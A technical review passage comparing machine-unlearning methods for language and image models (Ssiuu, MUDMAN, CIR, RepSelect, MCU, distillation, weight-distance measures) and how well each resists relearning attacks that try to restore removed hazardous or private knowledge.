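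Unlike the selective loss and the rule on weight size, an attribution penalty takes account of the direction in which each weight affects the answer. That is a reason to expect more from it, but the experiments don't establish that it would have passed where the others failed. Sondej and colleagues mostly tested their variants one at a time on a model with 14 million parameters, and they warn that they may have missed useful combinations. They trained the model to forget how to write Python, then fine-tuned it on Python again. Relearning a skill from the forget data itself is a far tougher attack than fine-tuning on three questions about celebrities.

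Sondej and colleagues ended up favoring Disruption Masking, which restricts updates according to their effect on retain data.

### Ways around the penalty

Yang and colleagues aim to keep negative contributions at their original level, but the formula compares each step only with the one before. A suppressor can therefore grow slowly with little penalty. Spreading it over many weights also lowers the penalty, because each weight's change is squared separately. The table shows the total penalty for producing a contribution of −4, before multiplying by λ and with everything else held fixed.

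| How the −4 arises | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One weight, in one step | 16 |
| One weight, in 100 equal steps | 0.16 |
| 1,000 weights, in one step | 0.016 |
| A supporting weight in a neutral neuron falls from +5 to +1 | 0 |

Spreading needs no special arrangement. At a single token, a neuron's score before its activation function is the sum of the scores of its incoming weights, so one new suppressing neuron with a thousand inputs may already have as small a penalty as the third row. The last row is the neuron from the previous example. Its only negative weight never changes, so the new suppressor adds nothing to the penalty.

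Ssiuu may reduce suppression in practice because its penalty slows weights that are becoming more negative and leaves supporting weights free to shrink. Unlearning stops when accuracy reaches the level of guessing, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the faster shrinking of supporting weights. Longer training would give the slowed weights more time to become suppressive. The penalty is also noisy because the published algorithm computes successive scores on successive batches. Unless each batch contains the whole forget set, part of the difference between scores comes from the change in questions.

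The penalty also covers attention weights, so moving the suppression into attention would not by itself avoid it. In the measurements on Llama, Ssiuu clearly reduced the growth of negative influence that gradient difference had caused. But attention can hide a fact in another way. Suppose a neuron contributes +3 because attention carries its value from a person's name to the place where the answer will appear. Weakening the query and key weights that support this link reduces the contribution to zero. Those weights had positive scores, so the change incurs no penalty, and D⁺ counts it as erasure. The value is still there, and restoring the link would restore the contribution.

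Freezing the queries and keys would prevent this, and Sondej and colleagues recommend leaving them out of unlearning anyway because changing them badly damages general performance. But the same thing can happen in an MLP, where the first layer can switch a neuron off. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves circuits dormant in this way, and that backpropagation then cannot find them to erase them further. Attribution scores depend on the same gradients, so they would miss dormant circuits too.

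Attribution scores could be badly misleading in Samanta and colleagues' small networks. In all 100 networks where features A and B shared an axis, B still raised its own pre-ReLU score after training had suppressed its output. But that score was mostly below zero, where ReLU's output and derivative are both zero. Attribution scores for that output would then be zero too, suggesting complete erasure even though restoring one bias brought back much of the detection.

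Knowledge can also return easily when unlearning has created no new suppressor. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks trained to recognise logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The weights of these networks show which neurons detect a clause and which suppress false alarms. Gradient ascent made a network stop detecting one clause but barely changed the direction of either kind of neuron's weights. Fine-tuning on only the other clauses then restored detection of that clause to 80% in 46% of runs.

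Another method subtracts the weight change that teaches a clause. A closer look at it showed that the weights of both kinds of neuron moved back almost exactly along the line they had followed during unlearning, so a small loss of support can be as easy to reverse as a small gain in suppression. Ssiuu's penalty does not require the +3 and +1 to reach zero, and its stopping rule ends training as soon as they are low enough for the model to fail the test.

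## MUDMAN, CIR, RepSelect and MCU: choosing which components to change

Ssiuu penalises weights that begin to count against an answer. MUDMAN, CIR, RepSelect and MCU instead restrict which weights or directions unlearning may change. All four are based on the same diagnosis, that the gradient of a forget loss points mostly along components that other data also use. On this view, following the gradient damages other abilities, and fine-tuning on related text soon repairs the damage and brings the forgotten facts back.

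For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over tokens,

G = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ,

where a_t is the activation entering the matrix and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Just before "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", a_t carries information about France, but also about capitals, English grammar and the likelihood that a name comes next. A step along G changes how the matrix responds to all of these.

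According to *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also makes it unlearn that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The false claim that Paris is the capital of Italy does not become less likely, and little of the effect carries over to languages with other alphabets. The post's tentative explanation is that the model mostly forgets what the English word "capital" means in this context.

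Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made the same comparison with Madrid and got 84%. This is the cosine similarity between the two facts' weight gradients in Llama-3.2-1B, so it predicts the side effect of one small step rather than measuring a model after unlearning. For the Paris sentence in other languages, the overlap was 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The word "capital" can't fully explain the overlap, because the Portuguese sentence contains it and the German one doesn't.

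Sondej and Yang also found that damage during unlearning predicts what an attacker can recover. In 50 runs, they recorded the model's accuracy on the forgotten facts when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model on other facts. Accuracy returned at most to the recorded level. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this pattern held, so the exact number means little.

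### MUDMAN: changing only the weights on which both losses agree

MUDMAN, short for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization, works with two models: the main model and a copy that plays the attacker. In each round, the algorithm

1. computes the retain gradient on the main model, adds it to a running average r, and moves the main model a step downhill along r;
2. trains the copy for one step on forget data, so that it gets better at what the main model should forget;
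3. computes the unlearning gradient u on the copy and divides it by its length;
4. sets u_i to zero for every weight i where u_i and r_i have different signs;
5. subtracts the rest, times a step size, from the main model's weights.

Every so often, the algorithm replaces the copy with a fresh one of the main model.

Sondej and colleagues call the fourth step Disruption Masking. To first order, a step of size η changes the retain loss by −η Σ u_i r_i, and after masking no term in this sum is negative. A-GEM, a method from continual learning, only makes the sum zero. With r = (1, 1) and u = (3, −2), A-GEM changes u to (2.5, −2.5), so the change to the second weight still raises the retain loss and the change to the first offsets it. The mask changes u to (3, 0). In the researchers' experiments, A-GEM helped but masking helped more.

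The guarantee holds only to first order, though. A well-trained model is close to a minimum of the retain loss, where r is small and its signs are partly noise. Much of the damage then comes from the curvature of the loss, which the signs don't capture.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Computing the unlearning gradient on a retrained copy is a form of meta-learning, in which training takes into account the effects of later fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues think it helps because retraining the copy reactivates circuits that ordinary unlearning leaves dormant, so unlearning can keep erasing them.

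One of their side experiments supports this. They computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, before any circuit could have gone dormant. This worked about as well as meta-learning early in unlearning but less well later, apparently because the stored gradient was out of date.

TAR, a method for making open-weight models resist tampering, also uses meta-learning. Traditional meta-learning trains several simulated attackers and adds up their gradients before updating the main model. MUDMAN instead trains one attacker for longer and alternates its updates with the main model's.

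Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, and that most of the gain comes from the mask. But they adapted TAR to their own training loop and left out its first stage, which adds noise to the model's representations. Their three models had between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters, and the targets were Python code and molecular biology. Normalising the gradient also helped. In one comparison on the smallest model, the forget loss after relearning was 8.5 with normalisation and 4.8 without. Meta-learning helped less consistently, and didn't help at all when the target was cruelty to animals.

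In the discussion of *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, Fabien Roger objected that approaches like meta-learning tend to be weak against attacks they weren't trained on. Roger found the drop in WMDP accuracy surprisingly small for a model whose loss on biology text had risen so much, and expected a larger drop from adding random noise to the weights. Sondej agreed that the drop was underwhelming, but attributed it to the method's low selectivity and the small overlap between the biology text and the WMDP questions. Meta-learning had seemed fairly general in Sondej's experiments, though Sondej had not checked this rigorously, and more recent experiments had gone well without it.

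MUDMAN's own results can't settle the matter, because Sondej and colleagues tested it only with supervised fine-tuning, the kind of attack it simulates.

### CIR: removing common directions from the update

The more recent experiments led to Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters directions instead of single weights. Sondej and Yang compared the two approaches on the Paris example. They used the gradient for Rome to decide what to protect, then compared the damage to Madrid with the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. The damage was 33% of the intended effect when they masked single weights and 5% when they masked whole rows and columns. Each token contributes a product g_t a_tᵀ, so the damage runs along entire rows and columns, and a mask on single weights misses much of it. The comparison covers only one fact in one weight matrix.

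Rows and columns are still crude, because a network can spread one concept over many of them. CIR therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each MLP matrix, it collects the activations and output gradients on the forget text. With m̂ as the direction of the mean activation and v₁, …, v_k as the top components, it replaces each activation a by

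a′ = a − (a·m̂)m̂, a_pure = a′ − Σ_{i≤k} (a′·v_i)v_i.

It treats the output gradients the same way and builds the weight update from the filtered vectors. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recompute them after each pass through the data. They assume that what many forget texts share is not specific to any one fact.

They also changed the loss. Circuit Breakers, their strongest baseline, reduces the cosine similarity between a model's current activations and the original ones. A model can achieve this by adding a long vector, as RMU does. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation and ten times as long, the cosine falls to 0.1 although the original activation is still there in full. Sondej and Yang's "MLP Breaking" loss uses the dot product instead:

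L = E[ ReLU(o·o₀) ] / E‖o₀‖²,

where o is an MLP's output and o₀ its original output. Adding a vector at right angles to o₀ doesn't change this loss at all. The choice of loss also affected which abilities the model lost. When they applied CIR to a loss on the answer's logit, the model stopped producing the answer but could still recognise it among four options. Losses on internal representations removed both abilities.

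In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed the baselines a 3% rise, since none had lowered accuracy by more than one point at 0.1%. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. After this attack, the reduction in accuracy from CIR was 80 times that of the best baseline on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity.

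Such multiples are unstable because the baselines' reductions were close to zero. An earlier abstract under the same title reported them as 30 and 6. The absolute accuracies are more informative. When *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reran CIR with MLP Breaking, accuracy on biology fell from 64.0% to 22.1% and rose to 29.7% after the attack. On cybersecurity, it fell from 57.6% to 20.2% and rose to 37.2%.

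Part of the rebound on cybersecurity may come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions, and the attack had raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option for 52% of those 21 questions and 14% of the other seven.

### RepSelect: one filtered step

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, turn CIR into a single update. They first train small add-on matrices on the forget text for one epoch, so that the unwanted behaviour is active when they compute the gradient. This is a lighter version of MUDMAN's simulated attacker. They then add up the gradient over the whole forget set and decompose it for each matrix as

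G = Σ_i λ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … .

RepSelect multiplies each of the top 512 components by λ₅₁₂/λ_i instead of deleting it, once for the activations and once for the output gradients. A component of strength λ_i therefore ends up with strength λ₅₁₂²/λ_i. If the largest component was 100 times as strong as the 512th, it is now a hundredth as strong as the 512th. RepSelect leaves the remaining components unchanged. After removing the add-on matrices, it subtracts a multiple of the filtered gradient from the weights.

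Sondej and colleagues tested this on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method before the edited model's predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by more than a small, fixed amount. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of the correct answer to WMDP biology questions. NPO was the best baseline in this comparison.

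| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

General ability hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy falling from 64.0% to 63.8%. The researchers had tuned RepSelect to resist fine-tuning on other hazardous facts, but the attacks it was not tuned against recovered even less. This is evidence against Roger's worry, at least for RepSelect.

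The paper's main claim is that RepSelect lowers the probability after fine-tuning 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline. In the table, RepSelect lowers it by 13.0 points and the best baseline by 2.0, a factor of 6.5. The strict limit on damage doesn't seem to fully explain the baselines' weaker results, because they still left the probability above 11% when Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit thirtyfold. At that setting, RepSelect lowered the probability to 0.5% but also greatly reduced the model's general ability.

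The correct answer may still rank above the wrong ones, so the probability of the wrong options would be a useful control. After the attack, the model's own written answers contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 25.2% for the best baseline and 28.3% without unlearning. A model that had never learned the facts would also produce some of those words.

The methods differed more when the prompt included examples. Without examples, an NPO model gave the correct biology answers a score of 0.139. When the prompt included five other questions with their answers, the score rose to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, so NPO had only hidden the answers. The RepSelect model's score stayed at 0.001. A fluent model that had only lost the facts would probably score higher by guessing, so RepSelect may have made the model avoid this kind of answer.

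### MCU: why relearning restores the dominant components first

CIR and RepSelect are both based on the idea that fine-tuning mainly repairs common components. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tries to derive this from σ_k², the variance of the forget features along the k-th principal component. The few components with large variance are "dominant" and the rest are "minor".

The derivation starts from the signal g(x) through which a forget loss affects the weights. For RMU and MLP Breaking, the paper treats this signal as the original feature vector minus a target. If the target is the same for every input, the signal varies along the same directions as the features. For gradient ascent, the signal depends on the input only through the features, so it is approximately linear in them when they are close to their average. NPO only rescales the gradient-ascent signal. If each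 training step moves the features in proportion to the signal, the squared movement along component k grows with σ_k².

Relearning follows the same logic. A fine-tuning step on an activation a changes the matrix's response to another activation b in proportion to a·b, and examples mostly overlap along the dominant components. After T steps, the recovered share of a change along component k is approximately

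1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T)

for some constant c. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 3% along the second. The paper adds that minor components mostly encode details of single examples, so an attacker's gradients from other examples tend to cancel out there, however long the attack runs.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. Gradient ascent changed the dominant components most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

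The derivation is weakest for RMU. It assumes that the target contributes little compared with the largest variance σ₁², but RMU works best when its target is longer than the activations, and then the target's squared length c² exceeds σ₁². The theorem also leaves out the effect of a constant push in one direction, which is the added vector itself. After T steps, this push contributes to the squared movement in proportion to T², while variation between examples, which the theorem keeps, contributes only in proportion to T. The paper does measure the same pattern of change and recovery for RMU, so its conclusion may still hold for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

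### What the projection does to an added vector

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) acts on the loss instead of the weight update. Let P be the projection that removes the mean direction and the top K − 1 components from a vector. MCU replaces RMU's forget term with

E‖P h − c·u‖²,

and MLP Breaking's dot product o·o₀ with (P o)·(P o₀). The main experiments use K = 32 for cybersecurity and K = 8 for biology.

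For RMU, this hardly affects the simplest solution. Adding the vector c·P u to every forget activation still removes most of the loss when c is large. A random direction u in 4,096 dimensions has on average 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of its squared length in the removed subspace, so P u is nearly the same as u.

For MLP Breaking, the projection matters much more. Let m be the mean of the original outputs o₀. If training adds a constant vector v, the average dot product without the projection is

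E[(o₀ + v)·o₀] = E‖o₀‖² + v·m,

which v can bring to zero by pointing against m. With the projection, the average is E‖P o₀‖² + v·P m. Since P removes the mean direction, P m is zero, and no constant vector can lower this average. ReLU doesn't change the conclusion, because it can only raise the average. The argument is exact if the loss divides by the average squared length, as in Sondej and Yang's version. MCU divides by each token's own squared length, which may leave a little room for an added vector.

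The table gives percent accuracy on 20% of the facts, before and after fine-tuning on the other 80%. Each MMLU column gives the unlearned model's score before the attack.

| Method | Cybersecurity before | After | MMLU | Biology before | After | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | | 65.1 | 64.0 | | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
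| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

MCU alone makes little difference to either loss on these two datasets, though it lowered RMU's accuracy after the attack from 64.3% to 54.9% on Deeb and Roger's questions about the years of historical events. It helps more when combined with CIR, and the best combination keeps accuracy on biology close to guessing. The test sets have only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so the 3.3 points that MCU adds to CIR on biology amount to about one question.

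The results for RMU with CIR also show that an edit can do little damage and still be easy to reverse. On cybersecurity, CIR reduced the drop in MMLU accuracy from 12.3 points to 1.0, but cybersecurity accuracy returned to 50.5%. However, the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.6%, which is above Sondej and Yang's threshold.

A control experiment supports the focus on dominant components. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing 32 random directions instead of the top 32 gave 37.6% on cybersecurity after the attack, no better than the 37.2% without MCU. Removing 32 lower-ranked components gave 36.9%.

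The evidence on the mean direction is mixed. On biology, accuracy after the attack was 35.4% when the researchers left this direction out of the projection and 26.4% when they included it, as one would expect if training had gone back to an added vector. On cybersecurity, the two accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights before computing each update, is also a useful addition to CIR. It brought CIR with MLP Breaking to 28.5% on cybersecurity, lower than the 31.6% with MCU. On biology the result was higher, at 31.4%.

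### Where the four methods disagree

| Method | What it selects | Data that guide the selection | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUDMAN | Single weights | Retain set | Blocks changes that conflict with the retain gradient |
| CIR | Directions in activations and output gradients | Forget set | Removes the most common ones from the update |
| RepSelect | Directions in the weight gradient | Forget set | Shrinks the strongest ones in the update |
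| MCU | Directions in hidden states or MLP outputs | Forget set | Removes the most common ones from the loss |

CIR worked best with components from the forget text. Follow-up experiments with RepSelect led its developers to recommend the retain set instead, along with division by the squared strengths λ_i². They justify this with a calculation. Among all updates with the same second-order effect on the retain loss, the one that unlearns most is proportional to

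Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹,

where Σ_a and Σ_g are the covariances of activations and output gradients on retain data. On RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, this version left Qwen3.5-9B with an answer probability of 23.8% after the attack, compared with 37.5% when the components came from the forget set. On WMDP, the two sources gave nearly the same results.

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the forget text varied 4.3 times as much as the retain text along the top ten components, but only 1.4 times as much along components 300 to 400. By that ratio, the top components are the most specific to the forget set, although Sondej and colleagues describe them as not specific to it. A better reason to avoid them is that the retain text also varies most along them, so changing them does more damage.

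CIR drops meta-learning, while RepSelect brings back a light form. On WMDP, RepSelect worked equally well without the add-on matrices, but leaving them out reduced the gain by 14–66% on facts about people, sycophancy and animal abuse. A model doesn't show tendencies such as sycophancy by default, so the gradient can miss them. The assumption behind CIR is also less likely to hold for tendencies, because one such as deceptiveness may appear in many texts and be among the common components that CIR protects. On animal abuse, RepSelect's advantage after fine-tuning was a 13% reduction in the probability of each token.

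Results also conflict on the effect of longer training. JensUn's forgetting became harder to reverse as unlearning went on, whereas Sondej and colleagues found that running RepSelect for longer increased unlearning before an attack but made it less resistant to the attack.

### Could each fact be hidden separately?

RepSelect changes the weights by −αG′, where G′ is the filtered gradient and α is a step size. Adding αG′ back would restore the original model exactly, but computing G′ requires the forget text, including the answers. An attacker who knows only other facts can estimate the part of the gradient that the facts share, but RepSelect has filtered most of that part out of G′.

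A selective edit therefore resists such an attacker even if it only suppresses the facts. Suppose unlearning leaves the link from France to Paris in place but adds an equally strong suppressor that responds only to France, and does the same for every other country. Fine-tuning on Italy and Spain would remove their suppressors but not the one for France, so Deeb and Roger's test would wrongly indicate that the link from France to Paris had been removed.

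Stronger versions of the attack have the same limitation, because the attacker still has to generalise from other facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on 80% of the facts. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity facts reached 58.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, but only 28.7% when it had been unlearned with MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU. Another attacker, who knew how RepSelect works, trained only along the minor components and recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did (2.7% against 3.8%).

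Rounding the weights, which doesn't depend on other facts, recovered nothing from RepSelect. A more sensitive test would take each forgotten question and compare the right answer with wrong ones in the middle layers, or rank the full answer texts. If the facts were still there, the edit would have suppressed them rather than removed them, but an attacker would have to undo it fact by fact. For someone who doesn't already know the answers, that may be no easier than learning them elsewhere.

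## Weight distance and distillation: when matching outputs is not enough

MUDMAN, CIR, RepSelect and MCU change fewer components than ordinary unlearning does, but they still start from the trained weights and follow a hand-chosen forget loss. Replacing that loss with a better target for the outputs may not be enough. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the best possible target, the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and the unwanted ability still came back quickly.

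### Imitating a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues pretrained small language models from scratch, so they could afford to build the retrained model as well as the original.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text |
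| Retrained model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition, subtraction and more English text |
| Data for the relearning test | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

They then trained two students to copy the retrained model. One student began with the original model's weights and the other with random weights. On text from both the retain set and the forget set, each student minimised

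KL(p_retr ‖ p_student),

the divergence between the retrained model's next-token probabilities and its own. The divergence fell almost to zero for both, so they responded to Korean almost exactly as a model that had never read any. In the language task, this training made a full pass through the mix of English and Korean that the original model had learned from.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both students and the retrained model on forget data for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and kept the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student with the original weights relearned the forgotten skill much faster than the retrained model at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as fast as the retrained model.

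All three models gave nearly the same outputs before the attack, so the difference must come from their weights. The first student is a practical example of Dolgova and colleagues' result that models with matching outputs can disagree after a single gradient step.

Because Korean is a skill rather than a list of facts, the test can't separate surviving knowledge of the language from a mere head start in learning it. Either way, the advantage came from the original model's training on Korean. The second student was trained on the same text with the same targets and didn't have it.

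The result matters for every forget loss that acts on outputs, including gradient ascent, NPO, the entropy loss and JensUn. None of them has a target as accurate as the retrained model's own predictions. If training a model to match those predictions over a full pass through the pretraining data still leaves the ability in the weights, choosing a better target cannot guarantee removal.

### Forgotten photographs that return without being shown

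An attacker can also restore a model's knowledge of individual forgotten photographs without having any of them. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then made it forget 500 atypical pictures of airplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a retrained model recognises ordinary airplanes anyway, so a relearning test on those would reveal nothing.

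After unlearning, the models classified about 50% of the 500 forgotten pictures correctly, much like a retrained model. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set alone, accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% for the models unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random labels, but stayed at about 50% for the retrained model.

The retain set still contains 4,500 other airplanes, so some of the recovery could come from the model becoming more likely to answer "airplane" again. But the retrained model was trained on those same airplanes and got only half of the atypical airplanes right, so the rest of the recovery must come from what the model learned from the forgotten pictures. The result also held when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes.

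Fine-tuning on test images, which the model had never seen, worked somewhat less well than fine-tuning on the retain set, so the memory of a forgotten image seems partly tied to the images the model learned alongside it.

### Two measures of how far a model has moved

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which models relearn. The first candidate was the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights,

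‖θ_unl − θ_full‖₂ = √( Σ_i (θ_unl,i − θ_full,i)² ).

The second was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_full + t·θ_unl, for t from 0 to 1.

If accuracy stays high all along the line, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them.

Both measures roughly predicted resistance to relearning. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random labels moved the weights only slightly, and there was no barrier between the SCRUB model and the original. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights moved them further, produced a barrier and resisted relearning better. There was also a barrier between the retrained model and the original, although both had started from the same random weights.

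The researchers turned these observations into three methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg minimises L_r(θ) − λ‖θ − θ_full‖₂, which rewards distance directly.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) minimises L_r(θ) − 0.001·L((θ + θ_full)/2), where the second loss covers retain and forget data. It tries to build a barrier halfway between the two models.

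On CIFAR-10, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning far better than the earlier methods, but they had the lowest test accuracy. CBFT built the highest barrier while moving the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider weight distance a more reliable measure than barrier height. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when they applied it to the larger ResNet-34 without retuning.

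Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg never use the forget set. They push the model away from its old weights and rebuild its performance by training on the retain set, which amounts to a partial retraining. Unlearning took about 2.5 hours, compared with 3 hours for the original training.

### Is distance a cause or only a marker?

A model's weights can move a long way without the model losing any knowledge. Multiplying a weight matrix W by −1 moves it a distance of 2‖W‖, twice as far as setting every weight to zero. The local flip from the three-class example, W(I − 2uuᵀ), moves W by 2‖Wu‖, twice the distance ‖Wu‖ needed to erase everything W does along the direction u. A loss that rewards distance therefore gives the reversible flip a better score than the deletion. Gradient descent could also reach the flip, because every step on the way leaves features at right angles to u unaffected.

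Both measures can be large when the only change is the order of the neurons. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The first neuron's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1. Swapping the neurons changes each of the four weights by 2, so the distance is 4, twice the length of the original weight vector. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, every weight is zero and so is the output, which is a complete barrier. Yet both networks compute the same function, and gradient descent would train them identically.

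*Unrolling SGD* (2021) uses such a reordering to show that identical outputs do not imply identical weights. Partly for this reason, *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) calls weight distance a flawed measure of how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one. In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) deliberately move weights along such symmetries during unlearning to stop an attacker from comparing the models before and after. This weakened privacy attacks, but they did not test relearning.

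Distance alone, then, cannot cause resistance. It could still be a useful marker if ordinary training rarely reorders neurons, and *Distance Is Not Enough* tests this on language models that had to forget TOFU's invented authors. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount recovered by fine-tuning was −0.36, so models that had moved further tended to recover somewhat less. Without the six models from the paper's own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10. In Llama-3.2-1B, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far (0.748 and 0.769). After fine-tuning on forget and retain data, the NPO model scored 0.33 and the RMU model 0.74 on a measure of how much forgotten text a model can reproduce.

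The paper proposes a score that depends on which weights moved. For each weight W_ij, let x_j^f and x_j^r be the typical strength of its input on forget and retain text. The score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D holds the squared weight changes, F_ij = |W_ij|·x_j^f/x_j^r and R_ij = |W_ij|·x_j^r/x_j^f. It is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that forget text uses more than retain text does. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the paper's own method. Part of this lead comes from telling pruned models apart from models trained with a forget loss, and the score is much less precise within the second group.

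The reasoning behind the score is that the gradient for W_ij contains the input x_j as a factor. Fine-tuning on text that never activates an input therefore doesn't change its weights, so an edit to them survives. But a suppressor attached to those weights would also survive, as it could after RepSelect.

In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, distance from the original weights was probably a by-product of overwriting. Adding noise and then training for a long time on retained images replaces the old weights, which moves the model far from where it started. One could check this by shuffling the neurons of a SCRUB model, which would increase its distance without changing its relearning curve.

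### What happens along the line

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, examined models whose weights lie on the straight line between those of an original language model and its unlearned version. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or books. Along much of the line, the models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain stretches. The ability to repeat passages word for word declined before the ability to answer questions about them, which Cheng and Amiri describe as suppressing first and unlearning later.

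The order describes points on a line, which training may not have passed through. Both measurements also use only the model's output, so the later stage may be stronger suppression rather than deeper forgetting. Word-for-word recall is fragile in any case. If the chance of getting each token right falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens falls from 61% to 8%, but the chance of a correct three-token answer falls only from 97% to 86%.

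A pure sign flip produces a similar sequence. In the three-class example, moving a fraction t of the way from W to −W multiplies the logits (4, 1, 0) by 1 − 2t. At t = 0.4, the probability of class 1 has dropped from 0.94 to 0.50, but class 1 is still the top answer. At t = 0.6, its probability is 0.20 and it ranks last. Confidence falls before the top answer changes, although a second flip would restore both.

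Cheng and Amiri also interpolated in a straight line between the weights of unlearned and retrained models. For most methods, though not NPO, the forget scores did not change smoothly along the line, which they take as a sign that unlearning and retraining work through different mechanisms. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that very different weights can produce similar outputs. But a barrier alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the swapped-neuron example shows.

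### Training for slow relearning

If fast relearning is the problem, a developer could try to maximise the time it takes. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define the delay as the area between the relearning curve and its final level,

∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt,

where E(t) is the error on the forget set after fine-tuning on it for time t, and E* is the error at the end. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay is at most

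(λ_max/λ_min)·(L_f(θ_unl) − L_f*).

The λs are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget loss, and L_f* is its lowest value. To raise the first factor, their method mixes a little fresh random initialisation N_t into the weights at every step. To raise the second, it adds gradient ascent:

θ_t = a·θ_{t−1} + (1 − a)·N_t − η∇L_r + cη∇L_f.

The derivation shows only that the upper limit on the delay rises, which allows a longer delay but doesn't guarantee one. It also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The area depends on the starting error as well as the speed of relearning. If the error falls exponentially at a rate k, the area is E(0)/k, so gradient ascent that makes the starting loss ten times as high makes the "delay" ten times as long even if relearning is no slower.

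In image classifiers, the method did combine a long delay with behaviour close to a retrained model's. When ResNet-50 had to forget a random 30% of Tiny-ImageNet, its average gap to the retrained model over four scores was 0.024 with the noise alone, compared with 0.050 for the best earlier method.

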